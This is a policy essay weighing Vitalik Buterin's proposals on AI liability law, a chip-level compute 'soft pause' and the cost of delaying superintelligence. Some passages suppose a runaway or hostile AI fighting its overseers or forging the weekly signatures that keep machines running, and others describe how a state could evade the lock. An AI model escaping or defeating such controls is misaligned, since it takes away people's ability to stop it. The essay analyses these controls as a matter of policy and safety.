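The United States relies mainly on law that predates AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits in August that accuse OpenAI's ChatGPT of contributing to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. It is still unclear whether product liability applies. The Future of Life Institute complains in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, and it has written a model state law to settle the question.

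The Trump administration supports liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not give AI laboratories a "liability shield", and he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, existing cybersecurity and product law may be too weak to establish liability. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide liability between the company that designs a system and the one that deploys it. The question Buterin started from therefore remains unsettled in American law.

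Members of Congress have offered several answers.

- The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would create a federal product-liability claim against developers and deployers and let states keep stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
- A Senate draft from September 2026 combines a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
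- Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

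The Senate draft is the best evidence for the precedent objection, because it combines a duty of care with a power to block models. Libertarians offered liability as a substitute for such a power, and the negotiators included both. But fear after incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in explains this at least as well as precedent does, since Congress had no AI liability law to build on. Some accelerationists have meanwhile pushed against liability. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht describes their calls in Illinois for regulation focused on deployment as code for liability shields.

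The European Union has gone further. Its revised product liability directive treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. The Union relied on this directive after the European Commission dropped a separate one on AI liability in February 2025. A claimant must still show that the software was defective, so the rule is milder than the one for dynamite, but the maker is liable for a defect even if it was careful. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data.

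Two features of the directive resemble Buterin's tax on control. A maker stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates, or missing updates, within its control. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model is therefore exempt, while a company that builds the model into a product is liable for the product's defects. The exemption is less clear for a large company that gives away weights to strengthen its other businesses, and European courts will have to decide whether that counts as commercial.

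## How would the compute pause work, and could it become permanent control?

Buterin would turn to the soft pause, an emergency cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's compute for one or two years, only if he became convinced that liability rules were not strong enough. He would use it if a nearly superintelligent AI showed signs of starting to do things that risked catastrophe. He gave no such trigger for building the mechanism for it, although somebody would have to do that years before any warning.

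Vitalik Buterin argued that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The Covid vaccines are a partial test of this claim. Regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the virus's discovery, compared with the usual ten years or so for a new vaccine, but the developers drew on decades of earlier research. This suggests a speed-up closer to ten times than a hundred.

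### A weekly signature for every machine

In the simplest version, governments register AI hardware and check where it is, so they know which machines to order shut down. Buterin also sketched a more advanced version that builds the control into the machines.

1. Manufacturers fit a trusted chip, designed to resist tampering, into industrial AI hardware. They leave consumer devices alone.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of the three has no ties to a military.
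3. The trusted chip looks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the machine runs for another week, and if even one is missing, the machine stops.
4. The same signatures work on every device, so the bodies cannot authorise one company or country and leave out another.

Optionally, the chip could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read, so that nobody could give them privately to a favoured customer.

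With this lock, every locked machine stops when the signatures stop, leaving only the compute in consumer devices and in industrial machines without the lock. The size of the cut therefore depends on how much of the world's AI compute is in locked machines, and the signatories cannot choose between a 90 and a 99 percent cut when they stop signing.

### How much time would a cut buy?

If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, cutting it by a factor *R* takes the world back by

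log(*R*) / log(*g*) years.

If the compute used to train frontier models grows fourfold a year, a tenfold cut equals about 1.7 years of growth and a hundredfold cut about 3.3. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry, currently estimates fivefold growth on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Training compute could grow faster than total capacity because companies enlarged their biggest training runs partly by running them for longer and using a larger share of the chips.

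| What is growing | Growth per year | A 90 percent cut equals | A 99 percent cut equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, older assumption | 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Frontier training compute, current estimate | 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |

Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and longer runs would make little economic sense. Without longer runs, annual growth would fall from fivefold to roughly 3.6-fold, and a tenfold cut in compute would then equal 1.8 years of growth.

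The growth rate also determines how long the lock takes to install. If every new industrial chip carried it from January 2027 and the world's capacity kept growing by 2.6 times a year, older, unlocked machines would still hold 38 percent of the compute a year later, 10 percent in about the middle of 2029, and 1 percent in late 2031. Owners would scrap some old machines sooner, but engineers would need time to design the lock and governments would need time to agree on it. If superintelligence arrives around the start of 2030, the case Buterin had in mind, the strong version would probably come too late, and governments would have to fall back on registering machines and ordering them switched off.

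These figures measure how far back in time a cut would set the world's compute, and the delay it causes could be shorter or longer. If factories kept shipping chips at the old pace through a two-year pause, the world would restart with almost seven times as much compute as it had when the pause began. More likely, companies would buy fewer chips because they could not run them, and the industry would come back smaller. Either way, all the locked machines would restart in the same week, because signatures that work on every device don't allow a gradual restart. That seems a serious flaw, since the weeks after a pause could be as dangerous as the weeks before it.

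The cut would also fall mostly on people who are not building superintelligence. Most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, as Epoch AI found, and the lock would stop a hospital's servers, and those of people using AI to build defences, along with OpenAI's. (Whether any delay is worth such costs is a separate question.)

### From supercomputer to laptop in five years

Buterin forecasts that a laptop will match today's supercomputers in about five years. Because the lock deliberately exempts laptops, the pause is only a stopgap. Once a dangerous system can run on a laptop, pausing the data centres will no longer be enough to stop it.

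A five-year lag looks too long for running a finished model. According to Epoch AI, in August 2025 a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on particular tests.

Training a model on a laptop is much harder than running one. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run AI benchmarks, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or roughly 3,000 to 100,000 over five years. But the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a laptop is weaker than one of them. So even if training became cheaper as quickly as running does, which nobody has shown, a laptop in five years could not replace today's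 largest data centre.

The pause therefore works best against a system that nobody has trained yet, and badly against a model that people have already copied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months overall and by six or seven in hacking, so a dangerous ability found in a closed model may soon be available to download. A pause would still limit how many copies could run at once. Buterin says that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it.

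### Sanders's moratorium on data centres

Buterin had a chance to apply the idea in December 2025, when the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to AI data centre construction. Sanders cited the effects of unregulated AI on jobs and children's development. He was probably the first member of Congress to call for such a halt, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025).

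Buterin answered on X that building a pause button, for use if the risk became acute, would be better than slowing everything now. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he wanted to treat very large clusters differently from consumer hardware. According to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he suggested that limits on the largest installations could slow AI more safely without holding back small projects.

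Unlike the compute pause, a building ban stops growth but leaves today's machines running. If capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold each year, a ban would take 2.4 years to reduce compute to a tenth of what it would have been, and compute would never fall below today's level. A ban is therefore useless in the emergency Buterin fears, in which an AI running on existing machines is already dangerous. Its drawbacks also apply whether or not the danger is real. But a legislature can pass a ban without new chips or the consent of three international bodies.

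Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill in March 2026. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared the gains, and that AI did not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026) says the bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, in an attempt to keep construction from moving abroad. The bill sets no end date. An accelerationist who fears a permanent pause has more to fear from these conditions than from Buterin's pause of one or two years, because politicians could argue indefinitely about whether AI harms communities.

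By August Sanders was asking AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Axios put that demand to nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates, and none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Halting data-centre construction had become much more popular: New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest centres, and candidates from both parties supported similar measures. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Buterin's answer is to spend the time building defences. Many voters who oppose data centres are thinking of their electricity bills, so they may not share that aim.

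### Could an emergency switch become permanent?

Governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. An accelerationist can argue that governments would also keep a switch for pausing AI worldwide, and that whoever controlled it would find new reasons to use it, such as an election, a trade dispute or a wave of unemployment.

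The weekly signatures strengthen this objection. Buterin intends a pause to last one or two years at most, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that limit. Any one of the three bodies can start a pause by withholding its signature, and the machines then stay off until all three sign again. This makes a pause harder to end than to start, when a measure that is supposed to be temporary should be easier to end.

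Buterin can reply that the switch is too blunt for most abuses. A government that wants to control people usually wants to target particular ones, but the switch cannot reveal what anyone is computing, silence one critic or spare one friendly company. A state that used it against a rival would also shut down its own AI, and the pressure to sign again would be enormous. This reply addresses the fear of censorship well, but it is weaker against blackmail, because a threat to stop everything is useful to any country that would lose less than the others.

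A designer could remove the worst of the problem by making the locked chips start again after, say, 104 missed weeks, though Buterin has not proposed this. The chips would need a clock that owners could not set forward, and a patient adversary would know when the pause would end. But permanent control would then require a new decision, whereas inaction is enough under the present design.

The pause could also become permanent if it spread to consumer hardware. Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would turn people against extending the lock to their own computers. That is optimistic, since many people already accept video games and office software that must check in with a server. And by his own five-year forecast, legislators who locked data centres because of what those machines could do will soon have the same reason to lock laptops. He avoids that conclusion only if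 the defences are ready by then. If they are not, governments would have to choose between giving up the lock and extending it to every home. In describing d/acc, Buterin has not said which they should choose.

### One refusal would stop the world

Requiring all three signatures makes it hard to keep dangerous machines running against the will of any one body. A hostile AI would have to steal or forge all three. But the requirement also makes it easy to stop the machines by mistake or out of malice, because one lost key, captured institution or successful cyberattack would be enough.

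Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance each year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful stoppage is about 6 percent a year and 45 percent over a decade. If any two signatures were enough, the ten-year figure would fall to about 1 percent. But two bodies would have to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous AI, and governments that wanted to keep racing would need to win over only two of the three. Buterin does not explain why he requires all three signatures, and he should, because his programme warns against single points of failure.

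Some of the danger is manageable. The signatures are small files, identical for everyone, that people could copy through any channel, so an attacker would struggle to keep them from one country. The bodies could also keep spare keys in separate places. A political refusal to sign is harder to guard against. Buterin has not named the three bodies, and few international organisations have both the independence to refuse a superpower and enough legitimacy to stop the world's computers.

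### Would states exempt themselves?

Buterin proposes the all-or-nothing rule because he worries that governments will exempt their militaries from any safety law. Officials can exempt some machines from a legal shutdown order, but there is no practical way to authorise one locked machine without authorising the rest. Random inspections would check that the machines had the lock.

The rule binds only machines that have the lock, though, and a state could order some without it. The obvious place for inspectors to start is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But China makes its own AI chips, so the scheme would need its honest cooperation, which Verdon does not expect.

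Cheating also gives a bigger advantage during a pause than before it. Suppose a government secretly keeps 2 percent of the world's AI compute in unlocked machines, which makes it a minor power in normal times. If everyone else then loses 99 percent of their compute, its share rises to two-thirds of what is left. With a 90 percent cut, its share would be about 17 percent. A deeper pause therefore gives more time to prepare but also gives more power to anyone who evades it. This seems to be the strongest objection to the design by d/acc's own standards, because d/acc exists partly to prevent one actor from getting so far ahead.

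Unequal restraint would not necessarily be better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that America should race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. Buterin replied that this could combine the faults of a race with those of centralisation, and that limits should apply equally to everyone. His proposal requires rivals to trust each other, while Aschenbrenner's requires one of them to win and then continue to behave well.

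### Better algorithms and unfamiliar chips

If the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it falls by a factor of 25 to 100 over two years. At that rate, researchers would make up for a tenfold cut in compute before the pause ended and might make up for a hundredfold one.

That overstates the problem. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to cheaper hardware and economic forces as well as better algorithms, and a pause would not make the stopped hardware cheaper to use. The figure also describes the cost of repeating an old result, which tends to fall faster than the cost of reaching a new one. Researchers need compute to find out which algorithms work, so a pause would slow their work too. Buterin adds that compute matters most in the early versions of a new approach. His pause would limit running models as well as training them, so it would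 cover systems that are cheap to train but expensive to run, which California's SB 1047 risked missing.

Some AI progress would continue during a compute pause, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. A two-year pause would therefore probably delay AI by less than two years, and developers might have more efficient methods to use when it ended.

New kinds of chip are a different problem. A law has to define industrial AI hardware, and a definition based on today's graphics processors could miss a machine that works on other principles. A broader definition would cover such a machine but also burden small firms that make experimental products. Verdon has a direct stake in the definition because his company, Extropic, makes AI hardware.

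### What chip checks can do in late 2026

Congress is considering a much more modest hardware control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting whether they have been diverted to a forbidden country.

The most ambitious mechanism uses timing to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a message that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much less informative, because distance and network congestion can cause the same delay.

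Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that the most robust approach would be to use timed signals and follow up suspicious cases with physical inspections, at a substantial but feasible cost. They recommended that a trusted third party run the servers. They also found serious shortcomings that they thought policymakers had neglected, and expected the system mainly to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

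This is encouraging for export controls but much less so for the soft pause, which has to meet a higher standard. A customs system that misses one chip in ten still stops most smuggling. But if the lock failed to cover a tenth of the world's compute, an intended 99 percent cut would become an 89 percent cut, and the unlocked compute would belong to whoever was most determined to keep going.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether even location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told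 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

The bill has moved quickly despite industry opposition. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. *Chip Security Act*, from the bill tracker wtfvote.us, gives the vote as 42 to 0. In July, senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

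Rehman (2026) read the committee's version as a layperson and noticed two weaknesses, described in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. It also lets the department choose among several, including "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler can prepare for if they come on a schedule. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason, and Buterin's plan relies on random inspections.

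| | Soft pause | Sanders's moratorium | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop industrial AI hardware in an emergency | Stop new AI data centres now | Detect smuggled chips |
| Where it applies | Worldwide, on equal terms | The United States, with a ban on some exports | Advanced chips that leave the United States |
| Who is in charge | Three international bodies | Congress | The Commerce Department |
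| Can it turn a chip off? | Yes, all of them together | No | No |
| Status in late 2026 | A sketch in an essay | A bill, announced in March 2026 | Under negotiation in the defence bill |

### Does building the switch make restriction normal?

Buterin says the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm. An accelerationist can answer that the ability changes what politicians consider. Today, a government that wants to stop the world's AI has to find the machines, pass laws and send people to enforce them. Once every machine has a lock, the government only has to persuade one signing body to withhold its signature, and people use a tool more readily when using it takes almost no effort.

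Proposals to build control into hardware do not always become normal. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting the government obtain the keys. Cryptographers and civil libertarians campaigned against it, the researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in 1994, and the government abandoned it within a few years. But it failed because people resisted it, and many of them held the values that later drew Buterin to cryptography. Accelerationists who resist his lock are following their example, although his lock, unlike Clipper, would reveal nothing about its users.

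Buterin's better reply is that chip restrictions are becoming normal without his help. The Chip Security Act is motivated by rivalry with China, so legislators can vote for it without accepting the doom premises. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that without location checks officials must either restrict exports broadly or let smuggling grow, and that the checks would let American companies export more chips.

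This is also the most likely way for a permanent switch to come about. A government that already has a register of chips, servers to contact them and a reporting duty on companies would need only one more step to add an off command. The United States alone would control that command, which would apply only to other countries' machines, and officials could use it selectively. Buterin designed his three signatures and all-or-nothing rule to prevent that kind of arrangement, and accelerationists who defeat his soft pause would still have to stop it.

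## Is slower AI progress worth the cost of delay?

Even if a pause worked exactly as Buterin intends, people would die during it of diseases that a more capable AI might have cured. He and Verdon spent about eight minutes of their March 2026 debate on whether anyone should slow AI down. Buterin does not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a human, but he thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. According to Coinlive, he said that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable.

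Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delay has downsides, but unlike them, he doesn't think four years is too long to wait. He doubts that humanity can choose the slower path. Verdon, who expects America and China to cheat on any pause, doubts it even more.

### What accelerationists think delay would cost

The accelerationist case starts with the people who die while AI is delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would result in about that many preventable deaths. Andreessen was referring to such deaths when he called holding AI back a form of murder.

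Delay would also make people poorer. Suppose AI raised economic growth from 3 to 10 percent a year. A world that waited four years for it would from then on be 23 percent poorer than one that had not waited. But it would reach any given income less than three years later than the other would, so this loss is easier to bear than the deaths.

Accelerationists add that rivals may not wait, in which case a country could delay its own AI progress without becoming any safer. They also fear that a pause might never end. Both possibilities make delay look worse, but it helps to start with the simplest case, in which everyone pauses and later resumes.

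### How much safety would four years have to buy?

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who die each year, *f* the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and *c* the amount by which a delay of *d* years cuts the risk of extinction. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

*c* × *N* > *f* × *D* × *d*.

With 60 million deaths a year, a four-year delay would lose at most 240 million lives, or 3 percent of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers extinction risk by more than 3 percentage points. Starting from Buterin's estimate of about 8 percent, it would have to bring the risk below 5 percent.

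| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in four years | Cut in extinction risk needed | How fast an 8 percent risk must fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 240 million | 3 points | 11 percent a year |
| Half | 120 million | 1.5 points | 5 percent a year |
| A tenth | 24 million | 0.3 points | 1 percent a year |

The figure of 240 million is an upper limit because it assumes that AI would prevent every death, including those from war and car accidents. However, a slow roll-out of cures would not reduce the figure. If hospitals took twenty years to adopt the new medicine, a four-year delay would make them start and finish that process four years later, and the total loss would be the same.

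The number of years gained by preventing a death matters more. If AI postponed each death by only ten years, a four-year delay would lose 2.4 billion years of life. Extinction would lose about 400 billion, since the average person has about 40 years left and would also lose the extra ten. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by just 0.6 percentage points. The accelerationist argument about lives lost to delay is therefore much stronger for people who expect AI to defeat ageing than for people who expect it to produce better cancer drugs.

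Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent their lives and a delay would not. If humanity would go on to produce another 800 billion people unless it went extinct, a four-year delay would only need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to break even. This holds even if AI would prevent every death. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that someone who counts future people equally could accept very long delays to lower the risk of extinction.

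But extinction has other possible causes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new dangers, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. In his view, delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise. Nobody has measured these other risks, but suppose they add up to 0.1 percent a year. Waiting four years would then add 0.4 percentage points of risk, which is fairly little, while waiting four hundred years would add 33. On these numbers, both of Buterin's judgements hold even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

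### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the simple version that he presented to Markus Academy (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year raises incomes and also carries some risk of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being that people get from what they consume:

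exp(−*r* × *t*) × *u*(*income after t years*),

where *t* is the number of years, *r* is the yearly risk and *u* converts income into well-being.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Suppose every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The best choice is then to use AI for 40 years, which raises incomes about 55-fold and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports this result as a willingness to accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

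The result depends heavily on how much extra money is worth to people who are already rich. If well-being levels off faster as income grows, approaching a ceiling, the best choice in one standard version of the model drops from 40 years to four and a half. Over that shorter period, incomes rise by 57 percent and the chance of extinction is 4.4 percent. The technology is equally dangerous and equally productive in both cases. An accelerationist who argues from wealth alone therefore has a weak case, unless he can show that people several times richer than today would still risk their lives for more wealth.

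The accelerationist has a stronger argument if AI prevents deaths as well as making people richer. Bostrom notes that the planner in Jones's model then accepts far more risk. This is because people who are already rich gain little from a tenth car but would still value an extra decade of healthy life.

In Jones's simple model, AI never becomes safer, so the planner gains nothing by waiting. Houlden added safety progress in a summary and extension, also called *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he announced an error in his computer code, which had found the best option among nearby ones instead of the best overall. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results did not, which suggests that numerical results in this field are fragile.

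### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives them more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

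Buterin is not proposing never, though, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. His assumptions lead to a simple rule. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying now, *k* the same chance after a successful launch, and *s* the rate at which the risk from AI falls. The best time to launch is when that risk has dropped to

(*m* − *k*) / (*m* + *s*).

Waiting another year exposes people to death from ordinary causes but makes the launch safer. If the risk of launching falls by 10 percent a year, these two effects balance when the risk is 19 percent. People facing a 5 percent risk should therefore launch at once, those facing 20 percent should wait eight months, and those facing 50 percent should wait about nine years.

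These results assume a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which Bostrom derives from 40 remaining years of life. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The true number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die in the next few years. With the actual rate of about 0.75 percent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 6 percent. Someone who starts from Buterin's 8 percent should wait between two and three years instead of launching at once, and someone who starts from 20 percent should wait about eleven years instead of eight months.

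| Whose survival counts | Yearly chance of dying | Risk to accept at launch, if it falls by 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07 percent | Almost none |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1 percent (extinction from other causes) | 1 percent |
| The average person alive today | 0.75 percent | 6 percent |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5 percent | 19 percent |
| Someone aged about 80 | 6 percent | 36 percent |

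The row for humanity uses the assumptions of the forum post *A simple model of AI deployment risk*. The post argues that most people who make decisions about AI probably care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they will accept more danger than is best for humanity. Bostrom reaches a similar result for a more sympathetic reason. He points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner.

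In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper alarming, partly because it leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom had done so much to make people care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

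Bostrom had said openly that he was setting future generations aside, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he added that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Haggstrom's point about consent is harder to answer. An accelerationist can correctly say that nobody has asked dying patients to consent to a delay either. But a patient can refuse surgery for himself, whereas launching a superintelligence on behalf of an 80-year-old also endangers her grandchildren.

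Bostrom does favour a brief pause just after developers have built the system, because he expects safety research to go fastest then, when they can examine it. In one of his scenarios, people who face a 20 percent risk at that moment should wait 1.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Buterin's soft pause is close to this in length and also in timing, since he would use it only when a nearly superintelligent AI already exists. But Bostrom wants researchers to spend the pause running and testing the system, while Buterin's pause would switch off most of the machines they would need.

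### If rivals do not wait

All of these calculations assume that the whole world waits. Suppose instead that one country pauses for four years and its closest rival is a year behind. The rival then builds superintelligence one year later than the first country would have. At most 60 million more people die because of that delay, but the pause could raise the risk of extinction if the rival is less careful.

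Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) accepts much of this but reaches the opposite conclusion from accelerationists. It responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants to slow the most advanced AI but calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to stay ahead.

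Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. The company would stop training more capable models, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume if its competitors did not follow. If they ignored the pause for six months, the company would lose only six months, not four years. Irving admits that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to arrange than an unconditional one, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

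Even a pause that rivals join could go wrong. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that people who care only about preventing catastrophe should still oppose a pause, because the versions governments are likely to adopt would set safety back. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A government might exempt its military, which would shift the work to more secretive programs that focus more on weapons. Or a pause might come too early, look pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Buterin shares the worry about military exemptions. He reserves the soft pause for an emergency, which reduces the risk of pausing too early, but the general slowing he endorsed in the debate lacks that safeguard.

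### Could AI development restart?

The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause now could mean never building superintelligence. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and to investment, which has grown enormously but depends on market sentiment. In wolajacy's view, a pause would frighten investors, the money would be hard to bring back, and progress would slow to the pace of Moore's law.

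If there is a real risk that a pause becomes permanent, the pause must reduce extinction risk by much more to break even. For people who expect AI to end ageing, a permanent ban is almost as bad as extinction, because everyone alive would get about 40 more years instead of 1,400. Each percentage point of risk that the pause becomes permanent therefore cancels about one point of reduction in extinction risk. If the risk of permanence were 5 percent, a four-year pause would have to cut extinction risk by about 8 points. That equals Buterin's entire estimate of extinction risk, so the pause would barely break even if it made AI perfectly safe.

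But the essay's own premises imply a long slowdown rather than a permanent halt. Moore's law would continue, and chips would keep getting cheaper until somebody could afford to try again. The slowdown could still be severe, because the compute used to train the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If compute only doubled every two years, the same increase would take almost five years. A 5 percent chance that a four-year pause turns into a twenty-year one would raise the required safety gain from 3 points to about 3.6. That increase matters, but it would not decide the question for most people.

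In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long halt is low. She finds it strange to assume that later generations would forget about something so valuable, or that people today must decide for them.

Both writers have some support from history. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers recovered both times. But no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Concorde had few customers at its prices, while AI has many, so AI seems more likely to recover from a pause. Civilian nuclear power should worry Buterin most, because it had customers and still stalled for decades in many countries when people were afraid of it. A pause that began after an AI had nearly caused a catastrophe would leave people afraid too.

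### What would people do with the extra time?

Waiting makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time, which for d/acc means building defences. Buterin argues that a short pause would be enough because a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The development of the Covid vaccines suggests a factor of about ten. The factor was similar for wartime manufacturing. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase, but this took five years, and a soft pause would last one or two.

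A hundredfold speed-up is implausible for most of the work, because some steps cannot be hurried. If even 5 percent of a project has to run at its normal pace, the whole project can go at most 20 times faster, however many people join it. For a factor of 100, that share has to be below 1 percent. Before authorising the Covid vaccines, for example, the American regulator wanted about two months of safety data on a typical volunteer after the last dose, and more money could not have shortened that wait. Programmers might fix software very quickly with help from AI, but refitting the ventilation of the world's buildings requires electricians to work on site.

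Buterin does not need a factor of 100, though. A two-year pause would lead to at most 120 million deaths, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of risk. If ordinary work lowers an 8 percent risk by a tenth each year, the risk would fall by about the same amount during the pause.

| Pace of the work during the pause | Risk after two years | Points gained, against a cost of up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 percent | 1.5 |
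| Twice as fast | 5.2 percent | 2.8 |
| Ten times as fast | 1 percent | 7 |

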